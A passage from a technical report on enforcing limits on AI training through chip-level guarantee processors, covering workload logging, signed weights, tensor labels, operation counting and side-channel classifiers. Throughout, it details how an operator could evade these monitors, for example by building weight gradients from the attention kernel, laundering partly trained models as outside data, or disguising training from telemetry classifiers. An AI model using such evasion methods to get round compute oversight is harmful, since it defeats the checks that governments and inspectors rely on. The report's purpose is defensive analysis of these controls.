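The guarantee processor has to identify which graph is running to enforce rules about graphs. Petrie and Aarne propose a compute graph declaration, in which the developer describes a workload as a series of atomic operations on blocks of memory. An entry might record that a GEMM reads blocks 12 and 40, writes block 13, and uses 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The declaration also has entries for transfers between chips. Together, the entries show how the workload produced every block.

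If the declaration is static, the guarantee processor checks the whole graph in advance and then verifies that the chip follows it. This suits a graph that reviewers have already approved. A dynamic declaration can come from the host or the accelerator. In that case, the guarantee processor verifies each entry as it arrives, adds it to a log, and periodically tests the log against the rules.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a framework-based option, in which developers can reach the hardware only through a restricted programming interface. The interface could leave out certain operations, or accept only static declarations, which would rule out loops that depend on data. It could also require developers to state a model's architecture in advance, which would make its size or number of layers trivial to check. If the interface can't express a forbidden computation, there is no need to detect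 it, so there are no false alarms.

However, developers would have to adapt their software. Building the interface from an existing framework such as PyTorch could also leave security holes, because it was not designed to resist attack. An interface that only left out backward operations would still allow training, because inference operations are enough for it, as with the kernels on the example list.

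Petrie and Aarne recommend that ambitious research concentrate on dynamic logging. They estimate that a description language and its checks would take about 20 person-years to develop, and that tools to translate kernels into that language would take four more.

### Recomputing a sample

A developer could declare one operation and run another, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor recompute a random part of each result. To check one entry in the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the processor reads a row of one matrix and a column of the other, 16 kilobytes in total, and performs 8,192 operations. Checking 100 entries takes about 1/170,000 of the arithmetic needed to compute the full product.

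If a fraction p of the entries is wrong, the chance that k random checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 100 checks, the chance is 99.4% if 5% of the entries are wrong, but only about 10% if 0.1% are.

Getting access to the data is likely to be harder than doing the arithmetic, because the next kernel may overwrite a result within a millisecond. Petrie and Aarne warn that badly timed checks could leave openings for attackers, while strict timing could slow legitimate work. A sophisticated attacker might also be able to falsify the data that the guarantee processor reads from the accelerator's memory.

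A correct result also doesn't prove that the chip did the work. Baker and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, meaning that the declared workload produces the claimed result, from uniqueness, meaning that nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without running the workload. Recomputation tests faithfulness, so an operator who copied a stored result would pass and could use the time saved for something else. To rule out such substitutes, Baker and colleagues would limit how much computation the operator can use to create them.

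Rounding is another complication, because it depends on the order of additions. If the checker accepts approximate matches, an operator can hide messages or modified software within the tolerance. Cankaya found that most language-model inference needs no tolerance. A verifier can reproduce it bit for bit from a record of five things:

- the model of GPU,
- the exact weights,
- how the software divided the model among chips,
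- the software versions and any custom kernels, and
- the batch size of every pass.

The exceptions were kernels whose threads add numbers to the same memory cell in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts how a GPU will round. For one attention block of a 4-billion-parameter model, its predictions matched all 71 million numbers they were compared with.

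This allows checks after the fact. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, rerunning 3,200 random sequences has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only one record in a million is false, because a thief needed a single request to encrypt a key, the chance is 0.3%. The method is also less ready for training, because some backward-pass kernels add numbers in an unpredictable order. Deterministic alternatives to these kernels exist.

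Undeclared work leaves no result to recompute. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an external cross-check that relied only on the supply-current patterns of declared work. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on one GPU, but an operator could prevent detection by training while the reference patterns were being recorded.

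### Models that route data at run time

Static declarations don't work for mixture-of-experts models, which choose their experts during the computation. CUDA graphs have a similar limitation. According to *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026), they suit fixed sequences but can't capture decisions made while a model generates text, although researchers have extended them to mixture-of-experts models.

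In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) found that these models also need 8 to 11 times as many launches per output token as dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

One way to keep the graph fixed is to run every expert and discard the results from those the router didn't select. In a model like Cohere's, which uses eight of 128 experts per token, this would multiply the experts' arithmetic by 16. A fused kernel that handles both the routing and the experts avoids this extra work. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) lists one among the standard inference kernels. The graph then contains the same launch every time, but the routing takes place inside the kernel, where the checker can't inspect it.

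With a dynamic declaration, the log can include the router's choices. Naming one of 128 experts takes 7 bits, so eight choices in each of 32 layers take 224 bytes per token. The guarantee processor could recompute a sample of these choices too.

### How much there is to log

Petrie and Aarne assume ten kernels per second at a kilobyte each, or 10 kilobytes per second per chip. The small Llama-1B model gives a very different figure. With separate kernels, Spector and colleagues count seven launches in each of 16 layers and estimate about 770 passes per second:

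7 × 16 × 770 ≈ 86,000 launches per second.

At a kilobyte per launch, that is 86 megabytes per second per chip, about 8,600 times the flexHEG figure. The estimate of 770 passes assumes 5 microseconds of stalling per kernel, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

| Workload on one chip | Launches per second | Log at 1 KB per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne's assumption | 10 | 10 KB/s |
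| Training an 8-billion-parameter model, 32,000 tokens per step | About 300 | 0.3 MB/s |
| Generating text with an 8-billion-parameter model, one request at a time | Up to about 60,000 | 60 MB/s |
| Generating text with Llama-1B, one request at a time | About 86,000 | 86 MB/s |

The rate for the larger text generator follows from *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), which counts about 323 launches per token for Llama-3.1-8B. The chip must read 16 gigabytes of weights for each token, so at 3 terabytes per second it can produce at most about 190 tokens per second.

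Training is closer to the flexHEG figure because each launch does more work. The estimate in the table assumes that a training step needs three times the 388 launches of a forward pass and takes four seconds. This is consistent with measurements in *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025), where GEMMs took about 60% of the forward and backward time when training an 8-billion-parameter model on eight AMD GPUs. The gaps between kernels stayed roughly constant per step, so their share of the time fell as batches and texts grew.

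Launches would fall to ten per second only if the average kernel ran for a tenth of a second, long enough to multiply two 27,000 × 27,000 matrices. Some megakernels could also reach that rate, but only because they hide the launch sequence.

Most of the 86 megabytes is repetition, because the model performs the same 112 launches in every pass. The guarantee processor could store those launches once, as a 112-kilobyte graph, and record each replay as a reference to it. If a reference takes 100 bytes, enough for the graph's hash, a hash of the input and a few settings, 770 passes per second would add 77 kilobytes per second to the log, about 1,100 times less than full logging.

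On 100,000 chips, the shortened logs would still grow by 7.7 gigabytes per second in total. Petrie and Aarne expect that large clusters would have to split up the analysis of their graphs, with each guarantee processor summarising its own part.

A reference to a graph gives only the information in that graph, so the entry must also include anything that can change between replays, such as the text length, batch size, weights or choice of experts. Otherwise, two different computations would leave the same record.

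## Restricting data and parameters

A guarantee processor could reject unapproved shapes, addresses and weights instead of logging every one the host chooses. The table applies four restrictions of this kind to the example list, for a host that can still launch the kernels in any order.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shapes and address ranges | Launches on single numbers, and kernels that overwrite weights | Circuits of gates, and any weights the host loads | Partly built: Honeycomb checks address ranges |
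| Signed, read-only instruction tensors | New programs for a megakernel | The usual program with different weights | Proposal |
| Signed weights | Programs held in weights, stolen models, and training that loads new weights | Prompts as programs, and computed results that the host passes to GEMM as weights | Tools for signing model files exist; enforcement on the accelerator is a proposal |
| Labels on every tensor | NAND from GEMM, and weight updates with GEMM | Products of computed results in other kernels | Proposal |

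### Shapes and addresses

The simplest rule limits each launch argument to a range. For GEMM, the first matrix would have to come from a region for token data and the second from a region for weights, and the result would go back to the token region. The dimensions would have to match a layer of an approved model. The scale factors would have to be fixed numbers, because a kernel that reads a scale factor from memory can be used to multiply two data values.

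Honeycomb already checks launch arguments against preconditions, so a requirement that GEMM's second matrix lies in the weight region would be just one more.

Fixed shapes make gates slower, because the host can no longer launch a kernel on a single number. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 arrays elementwise moves about 100 megabytes, which takes an H100 about 34 microseconds, compared with about 1.3 microseconds for a tiny launch. But a list for chatbots also has to allow the vectors of a few thousand numbers used to generate one token at a time, and a launch on one of these takes hardly longer than a launch on a single number.

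The address ranges stop GEMM from multiplying two computed bits, but elementwise multiplication still gives ab in one launch. Two more launches turn that into 1 − ab, the NAND of a and b. The 460,000 gates in the earlier encryption estimate would then take about 1.8 seconds instead of 0.6. These rules therefore add almost no protection for a small secret while the host controls the launch order.

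### Signed instructions and signed weights

For a megakernel, the guarantee processor would hash the instruction tensor, check that the hash is on a signed list, and keep the tensor in memory that kernels can read but not write. Cohere's megakernel would need an exception for the experts' tasks, which the GPU queues while the kernel runs. A designer could sign the task formats and allow only expert and token numbers in the queue.

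Requiring signed weights stops the NAND construction for the Llama-1B megakernel, while signing only the instruction list doesn't. The guarantee processor would hash each weight tensor as it enters the accelerator and reject any that reviewers haven't signed. This also keeps out Loom's weights and those of a stolen model, even if its architecture is approved.

Hashing takes little time even for very large models. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). At four bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. A processor that hashes 2 gigabytes per second would need about 12 minutes, but the launch announcement recommends at least 64 accelerators, and 64 guarantee processors working in parallel would need 11 seconds.

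The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposes a related measure, encrypting weights so that only specific devices can use them. A company guarding a model would want both this encryption and signatures, which keep unapproved weights from running on those devices.

Neither measure controls what the host passes to GEMM once the signed weights are in memory. If the host passes the address of a computed result instead of the address of a weight matrix, the kernel multiplies by that result.

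### Labels

To close this gap, the guarantee processor could label every tensor as a weight, an input or a computed result. A tensor would count as a weight only if its signature matched, and everything a kernel writes would count as computed. The second matrix in GEMM, the learned factors in RMS normalisation and the table in table lookup would have to be weights.

The rule has to exclude inputs as well as computed results. Otherwise, the host could copy a result to its own memory and load it again as an input.

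The labels block backpropagation with GEMM at the weight gradient. The checker allows the forward pass, XW, because W is a weight. It also allows the input gradient, dY·Wᵀ, if GEMM has a flag for transposing W. It rejects the weight gradient, Xᵀ·dY, because that multiplies two computed results. It also rejects the weight update, because that would write to W.

### Attention as temporary weights

The same rule cannot apply to the attention kernel, because its purpose is to multiply queries, keys and values by one another, and all three are computed results.

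Linear attention, a simpler version without the softmax, shows why this matters. For a query q, it multiplies each value vⱼ by the dot product of q with the matching key kⱼ, and adds up the results:

output = Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = Mq.

The layer multiplies the query by M, a matrix of computed results, just as an ordinary layer multiplies its input by its weights. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that linear attention is equivalent, apart from normalisation, to an early-1990s design in which one network learns to write the weights of another.

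These temporary weights can hold the result of training. In the earlier training example, one gradient step changed a layer's weights from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −0.9. Suppose instead that the weights stay locked and the two tokens, (1, 2) and (3, 1), serve as keys. The values are the tokens' errors, 1 and −1, multiplied by the learning rate of 0.1. A new token, (2, 1), has dot products of 4 and 7 with the keys.

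| Method | Calculation | Output for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Updated weights | 0.8·2 − 0.9·1 | 0.7 |
| Locked weights plus linear attention | (1·2 − 1·1) + 0.1·4 − 0.1·7 | 0.7 |

The two methods give the same result for every token. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a sum of products of errors and inputs, and M has the same form.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that one linear attention layer can perform one gradient step on a regression problem, reading the training examples from the prompt. They gave explicit key, query, value and projection matrices that do this. They also trained such layers on random regression problems, mostly with ten inputs and ten examples each. The trained layer had the same loss as a gradient step and made almost the same predictions. Models with several layers learned to do better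 than plain gradient descent.

### Getting a matrix product out of the attention kernel

The kernel on the example list includes softmax, but a host that chooses its inputs can nearly cancel it. The host supplies every key and value a second time with both signs reversed. If sⱼ is the score of key j, the exponentials combine to give

output = Σ sinh(sⱼ)vⱼ ÷ Σ cosh(sⱼ).

For small s, sinh(s) is close to s and cosh(s) is close to 1. With N original keys, the output is therefore close to Σ sⱼvⱼ ÷ N, which is linear attention scaled down by a factor of N. If all scores are between −0.3 and 0.3, this approximation is accurate to within about 5%, and rounding to 16 bits adds an error of a few per cent. Gradient descent can still work with errors of this size.

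The host can now recover the weight gradient by passing the attention kernel the rows of an identity matrix as queries, X as keys and dY as values. The kernel returns a multiple of Xᵀ·dY. The host adds up these gradients in an ordinary array, D, which contains all the changes training would have made to W. Each later forward pass computes XW with GEMM and XD with attention, then adds them.

If keys and values have 128 entries, each product takes four times as many operations as with GEMM, because supplying everything twice doubles the work and calculating the scores doubles it again. If a GEMM of the same size counts as one unit, direct training takes three units. The evader needs one unit each for XW and dY·Wᵀ, and four each for XD, dY·Dᵀ and Xᵀ·dY, or 14 in total. That is 4.7 times the work, and adding up partial results in memory might make training take five to ten times as long. No one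 has published a measurement of this method.

Fine-tuning takes even less computation. If D is the product of two thin matrices of rank 16, as in a LoRA adapter, the forward pass through a 4,096 × 4,096 layer needs only about 3% more arithmetic.

If kernels can be launched in any order, labels would therefore slow large-scale training, but by far less than the factor of 400 at which hosts break even. Removing the attention kernel from the approved list would force an evader to build the forbidden products from elementwise multiplication, at about 1/800 of GEMM's speed. That would be slow enough to pass the break-even point, but the remaining kernels could no longer run the models the list was written for.

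Labels are much more effective when combined with an approved graph. The attention kernel then receives only queries, keys and values that GEMM has computed from the tokens with signed weights. The host can't insert an identity matrix, and the graph has no launches that calculate errors. The checker should also accept only token numbers as input. Otherwise, the host could write vectors directly into the first layer and train them without changing any weights, a technique called prompt tuning.

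### What an approved model learns from its prompt

That leaves in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If in-context learning in ordinary chatbots were equivalent to gradient descent, anyone with access to a chatbot could train it through the prompt.

The evidence for such an equivalence is weak. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that earlier experiments trained models to learn from examples, while real language models train on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the key and query matrices in von Oswald and colleagues' construction would be more than 99.99% zeros, far more than Shen and colleagues found in LLaMA's actual weights. LLaMA-7B's predictions also changed when the same eight examples appeared in a different order, whereas gradient descent on a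 whole batch gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

Another result applies to every prompt but has less to do with training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider the first weight matrix, W, after an attention layer. Suppose the attention layer outputs a without the prompt and a + δ with it. The model would give the same answer without the prompt if someone replaced W with W + ΔW, where

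ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ ÷ |a|²,

because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). They also write the effect of successive tokens as a series of gradient steps, but note that any series of additive updates can take that form.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the formula to current designs and tested it on two small Gemma 3 models. With the changed weights and no prompt, the models produced nearly the same scores as the originals with the prompt. But ΔW depends on the token, so Goldwaser and colleagues had to recalculate it for every token they generated.

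A checker can't label the implicit weight change ΔW, because the chip never computes it during a normal run. A rule against any such change would forbid all prompts.

Some models do store their temporary weights. The one-million-token Kimi K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, in about three of every four attention layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Its update comes from the delta rule that Schlag and colleagues introduced to linear attention:

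M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ.

The layer looks up the value M returns for key k and moves it a fraction β of the way towards the new value v. This is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error |Mk − v|²/2, as *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) also derives. Kimi's version first shrinks M, at a separate rate for each entry of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the full formula.

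Kimi K3 therefore performs gradient descent in most of its attention layers for every token it reads or writes. Petrie and Aarne hope to see a test for gradient descent developed. Such a test would flag every reply from Kimi K3 unless it could distinguish these small updates from training.

The updates can't replace a large training run, because M is small. Schlag and colleagues explain that when keys have d entries, the matrix can keep at most d associations fully separate. With 128-entry keys, later tokens start to interfere with earlier ones after 128 associations. The delta rule helps the layer choose what to overwrite but doesn't enlarge the matrix.

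### Enforcing the rules in memory

Operating systems have long had a similar rule for programs. A page of memory may be writable or executable, but not both, so an attacker who writes data into a program's memory can't run that data as code. On an accelerator, the equivalent rule would let kernels write to a region of memory or use it as weights, but not both. The guarantee processor would load a tensor, verify its signature, and only then open the region for use as weights.

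Attackers got around the operating-system rule by chaining together pieces of existing code. Attention leaves the same kind of gap on an accelerator because an evader can use ordinary data to steer an approved kernel without writing to a weight region.

The labels resemble those used in information-flow control, which tracks how data from different sources spreads through a program. Each value has a label, and the result of an operation takes the least trusted label among its inputs. Some systems trace the labels through the code before it runs, which would suit an approved graph, while others update them during the run, which would suit kernels that can be launched in any order.

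Kernels work on whole tensors, so the checker needs only one label per tensor and doesn't have to track every number, which would be slow. The 32-layer model on the example list has 227 signed tensors: five weight matrices and two sets of normalisation factors per layer, plus three tensors outside the layers. The checker has to look up at most four addresses per launch. Even at 86,000 launches per second, that is about 340,000 lookups per second, a light load for a small processor. Ensuring that the checker sees every launch is harder.

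### Enforcing the rules at the host link

Labels also need a trustworthy starting point, so the guarantee processor can assign them at the link where data enters. It can hash each incoming tensor and label it as a weight if the hash is on the signed list, or as an input if not. Checks are needed both at the link and in memory, because the link check doesn't cover what kernels do with the data afterwards and a memory check can't establish where the data came from.

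Petrie and Aarne propose a simple version of these labels to trace data through a cluster. For each source that contributed to a tensor, one bit would record whether the source was another accelerator or unknown outside data. The log would also include a hash of any outside data. Tensors that move between accelerators need cryptographic protection so that nobody can alter them or their labels on the way. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating everything on an H100's host bus would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, and that doing the same for its links to neighbouring GPUs would take about 3%.

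Temporary weights need this protection too. According to SemiAnalysis, the serving program vLLM saves Kimi K3's attention matrices every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so a later request can continue from there. Serving software commonly moves such saved data to the host's memory when the GPU's memory fills up. If the guarantee processor accepted the data back unchecked, the host could return an arbitrary matrix and so load unsigned weights. An authentication code on each saved matrix, made with a key the host doesn't have, would prevent this.

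### Costs to legitimate users

The most obvious loss is fine-tuning, which the rule against computed weights is meant to block. A company that both serves and fine-tunes models would need separate machines for the two jobs and a new signature for every model it moved between them.

**Adapters.** Many companies keep one base model in memory and swap adapters for different customers. Checking an adapter's signature takes little time, because a rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix. Getting the signature could take much longer if a person has to approve each adapter. Exempting adapters would avoid the delay but make forward-only training possible again, since Li and Ding stored its weight changes as adapters.

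Some research systems compute adapters while they run. *SHINE* (2026) describes a network that reads a text and produces an adapter in a single pass, so the main model can answer questions about the text without having it in the prompt. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines the adapters for several documents into one of fixed size, because storing one for every document becomes impractical. *vSFT* (2026) applies the idea to agents that update their weights in response to a supervisor's comments. A reviewer could not sign these adapters in advance. *HypeLoRA* (2026) is easier to accommodate because its network can produce the adapters once, before the model goes into service.

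**Weights that change during use.** *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) changes a model's own weights as it processes input. The method updates the last of the three matrices in a feedforward block and leaves the other two frozen, according to *Select-TTT* (2026). A designer could allow this by keeping the changes in a separate, size-limited tensor with its own label, but an evader could also use that tensor for training.

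**Merged and requantised weights.** Companies often merge an adapter into the main weights, or round 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Either change produces a different hash, even though the new weights are derived directly from signed ones. Operating systems make an exception for just-in-time compilers, which generate new code while a program runs. The guarantee processor could make a similar exception for new weights after recomputing a random sample of them. Checking one entry of a matrix merged with a rank-16 adapter takes only 16 multiplications and 16 additions. The adapter would also need a signature, or companies could use merging to load arbitrary changes.

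**New models.** Every new model needs approval, as does every intermediate version a research team wants to test. Approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it appears, because reviewers can't tell from a model's weights how it will behave. A model with fixed weights can even train another network, as in Giannou and colleagues' 13-layer design. They caution that their hand-built networks have nothing in common with how real language models train, so such abilities are unlikely to appear by accident.

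A developer might still add them on purpose. Loom's 4.7 million parameters would make up only 0.06% of an 8-billion-parameter model, and its roughly 8,000 nonzero weights would be about one in a million of that model's parameters. Reviewers should therefore be more willing to sign a widely used public model than one the data centre's owner has supplied.

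## Adding limits that hold whatever the kernels compute

A guarantee processor can count operations regardless of their purpose, whether they belong to an approved model, a circuit of logic gates or a training run pieced together from inference kernels. The hard part is adding up the counts from thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne describe a method for chips whose guarantee processors sit on the only path for data in and out. Each guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and logs every other chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds.

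1. Before a workload starts, the operator switches each chip off for long enough to erase its memory.
2. The chip's guarantee processor creates a new session identifier and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its entire log to the front.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

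Suppose chips A, B and C work together. The last column shows the result if each chip instead kept one running total and added every total it received.

| Event | Log afterwards | Sum of the log | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B and C | On A: A 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations on A's result and sends its own result to C | On B: A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
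| C performs 500 operations on both results | On C: A 2,000, B 1,000, C 500 | 3,500 | 5,500 |
| A performs another 600 operations, then receives C's result | On A: A 2,600, B 1,000, C 500 | 4,100 | 8,100 |

The count of A's first 2,000 operations reaches C twice, once directly and once through B. The running total adds it both times, while the log has only one entry for A. Keeping the higher count is safe because a session's count never falls, so the higher count includes the lower one. The three chips actually performed 4,100 operations.

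The log is small. Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for each identifier and 12 for each count, so a log of a million sources takes about 30 megabytes. By comparison, chips training an 8-billion-parameter model exchange 16 gigabytes of gradients at a time.

Streaming complicates the method, because a chip may keep computing after sending the log but before sending all the data. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance for these operations to the log and stop the transfer if the chip exceeds that allowance. The allowance doesn't build up as data passes between chips, because each recipient takes a maximum instead of a sum.

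The count can still be too high or too low. It includes everything a chip has done since its last restart, even unrelated work. It can also miss work that never leads to a message, such as a chip's failed attempts to generate useful training examples.

### Results disguised as outside data

Restarting the chips resets the log to zero, so a developer could still load a half-trained model as outside data, as described earlier. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering.

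One proposed remedy is an audit. The guarantee processor records the hash and size of all outside data. An auditor inspects the same data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample, and certifies the hash if people produced the data. The other is the three-month delay. To prove a file is old enough, the developer could show that its hash appeared in a public blockchain at least that long ago.

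Small amounts of data could enter without either check, as long as the log records the total. With an allowance of one gigabyte a day, smuggling in an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take 16 days, and a 405-billion-parameter model would take more than two years. Ansari lists distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's outputs, among the ways around compute thresholds. Two billion tokens of such text take up roughly 8 gigabytes, or eight days' allowance, and an auditor might struggle to distinguish them from human writing.

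### Why the count survives composition

A program composed from approved kernels uses at least as many operations as its useful work requires, and usually more, and the counter counts them all. If the slowdown is 10, a cap of 10²⁶ operations leaves an evader 10²⁵ operations of useful training. Loom's slowdown of 10¹⁰ reduces that to 10¹⁶, which one chip could perform directly in 25 seconds.

This holds only if the counter counts everything that does useful work. A table with 65,536 entries can multiply any two 8-bit numbers without arithmetic, so the guarantee processor should count memory traffic too. Lookups are still a poor way to avoid the cap, because memory speed limits them as much as it limits elementwise operations. How much the counter adds for each operation should also depend on the number format, because one 32-bit multiplication can do the work of two 8-bit ones, since (a +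 2¹⁶b)·c = ac + 2¹⁶bc.

A cap on operations does nothing for small secrets, because encrypting a key uses a negligible part of the budget even at Loom's slowdown.

The local count could come from the chip's performance counters, from the kernels it runs, or from an estimate based on power use. H100s already count their operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak against an adversary because they were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Ansari found no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter, and cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

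### Memory, links and cluster size

Some limits, such as a cap on memory, require no counting. A chip with only 20 gigabytes of memory available could still serve an 8-billion-parameter model. Training that model with Adam takes about 128 gigabytes, so it would require at least seven such chips or the host's memory. Training a LoRA adapter takes much less, so a memory cap would not reliably stop fine-tuning.

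A limit on cluster size would restrict how many chips can share the work. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the operator declares which chips may send data to which. Each guarantee processor can then request approval from an outside authority, create an encryption key, and send it only to the approved recipients. Chips outside the group can't read the data. Limiting both size and duration also limits the operations in a run. For example, a group of 1,000 chips performs about 10²⁵ operations in 290 days. As with a counter, the developer could try to carry the results over into the next group.

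Slow links between groups are a weaker barrier to training than they used to be. Ansari describes a proposal to keep connections outside an approved group below 1 gigabyte per second. At that speed, sending 16 gigabytes of gradients takes at least 16 seconds, while the arithmetic for a batch of 32,000 tokens per chip takes about four. But a training method that exchanges updates only once every 100 steps would reduce communication to an average of 0.16 seconds per step. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

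Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that splitting training between data centres will reduce efficiency only slightly. They call this assumption pessimistic and conclude from it that verification must cover small data centres too. Otherwise, an evader could get around a limit on each site's cluster by combining several sites.

### Recognising training from its side effects

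Limits on resources can't distinguish training from a large amount of inference, but a classifier might, using measurements such as power, memory use and communication. Petrie and Aarne see several advantages in this approach. Developers don't have to change their software or reveal it to an auditor, and an evader has to keep several kinds of measurement consistent. Inspectors can also save the records and run a better classifier on them later, so an evader who needs the violation to stay secret risks being caught long afterward.

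An open adversary, who doesn't mind being caught trying, is a harder case. Petrie and Aarne warn that such an adversary could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until the classifier accepts it. Keeping the classifier secret would help, but that is hard to do against a state and impossible under a treaty whose members insist on inspecting the mechanism.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this contest in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine built-in measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, in about 1,400 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Then, for five rounds, they alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier.

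In the last round, the evader could examine the previous classifier, and the best disguise escaped detection 94% of the time. After retraining on some of that round's disguises, the classifier detected those every time and 43 to 87% of the ones left out. Training runs spread over several GPUs were much harder to hide, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, because the communication between chips provided more evidence.

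The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the 30-second samples that contained no training. At that rate, 10,000 chips that only served models would produce about 300 false alarms each time they were all sampled, so inspectors would need to combine many samples before acting.

The built-in measurements also pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could fake readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-resistant counters and signed readings.

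Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the step in which the optimiser updates the weights. The chip draws less power during this step because memory speed limits it.

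They also tried four disguises, testing the classifier on each one after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the optimiser's dip in power raised detection of the hardest to at least 98%. However, they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the rule would work on a new disguise.

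For the four models with published figures, disguising training reduced its speed by 28 to 69%, which makes a run take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The experiment used only one GPU, and it recorded inference only while models processed prompts, not while they generated replies. Neither study describes a disguise that used forward-only training or a backward pass built from inference kernels, so the detection rates may not apply to an evader limited by an allowlist.

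### Timing the answers to puzzles

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for measurements that would work even if neither the host nor the GPU could be trusted. An outside challenger sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took to arrive. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. They tested four kinds of puzzle on an H100 and a T4, an older and smaller GPU.

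| Measurement | The GPU's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzles | Try inputs until a memory-intensive hash function gives a small enough output | On the T4, a 1.1-billion-parameter model delayed answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model delayed them more |
| Sequential puzzles | Square a large number repeatedly, where each step needs the previous result | Times on the T4 were much more regular than for hash puzzles, and changed when a language model was running |
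| Matrix puzzles | Find a solution by multiplying 32,768 × 32,768 matrices | On the H100, larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory residency | Compute a hash from 60 gigabytes of random data that must stay in GPU memory | On the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the host's memory |

The challenger can check a matrix product C = AB by choosing a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. Five such checks take about 2,000 times fewer operations than computing one of these products.

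The first three measurements have to run continuously, which uses extra power and slows the GPU's ordinary work. The memory test runs at random moments and has almost no effect on speed, but it occupies most of the memory. It could therefore serve as a memory cap, since 60 gigabytes of test data on an 80-gigabyte H100 leaves only 20 for other work. In one trial, a 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the test data out of the GPU, causing a visible delay.

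Monfared and colleagues show clear differences between the timings but set no detection thresholds and report no error rates. The puzzles also measure how busy a chip is, not whether it is training, so they are best suited to checking that a supposedly idle chip is idle.

On an allowlisted chip, the puzzles would need approved kernels too. GEMM can do the multiplications for the matrix puzzles, but the other puzzles need new kernels. A general hashing kernel would give a thief a fast way to encrypt, because hashing a secret number together with a counter produces numbers that can mask data. Only the guarantee processor should therefore be able to launch it.

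### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has tried to slow one kind of computation by recognising it. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that the company wanted to sell to gamers, so it announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 would detect the Ethereum mining algorithm and roughly halve its speed.

The limiter covered only that algorithm, and the card mined other currencies at full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*. Within weeks of the launch, one of NVIDIA's own drivers restored full Ethereum mining speed, as btarunr reported in *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated*. NVIDIA put revised limiters on later cards, but third-party software eventually recovered all the lost speed on one version and 90% on the next, according to TechPowerUp.

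In October 2022, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* reported that a new driver had dropped the limit without mentioning it in the release notes. Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs* cited tests by PC Gamer that also suggested the limit was gone. Ethereum had by then switched to a system that doesn't need mining, so there was little mining left to limit. eTeknix linked the removal to this switch.

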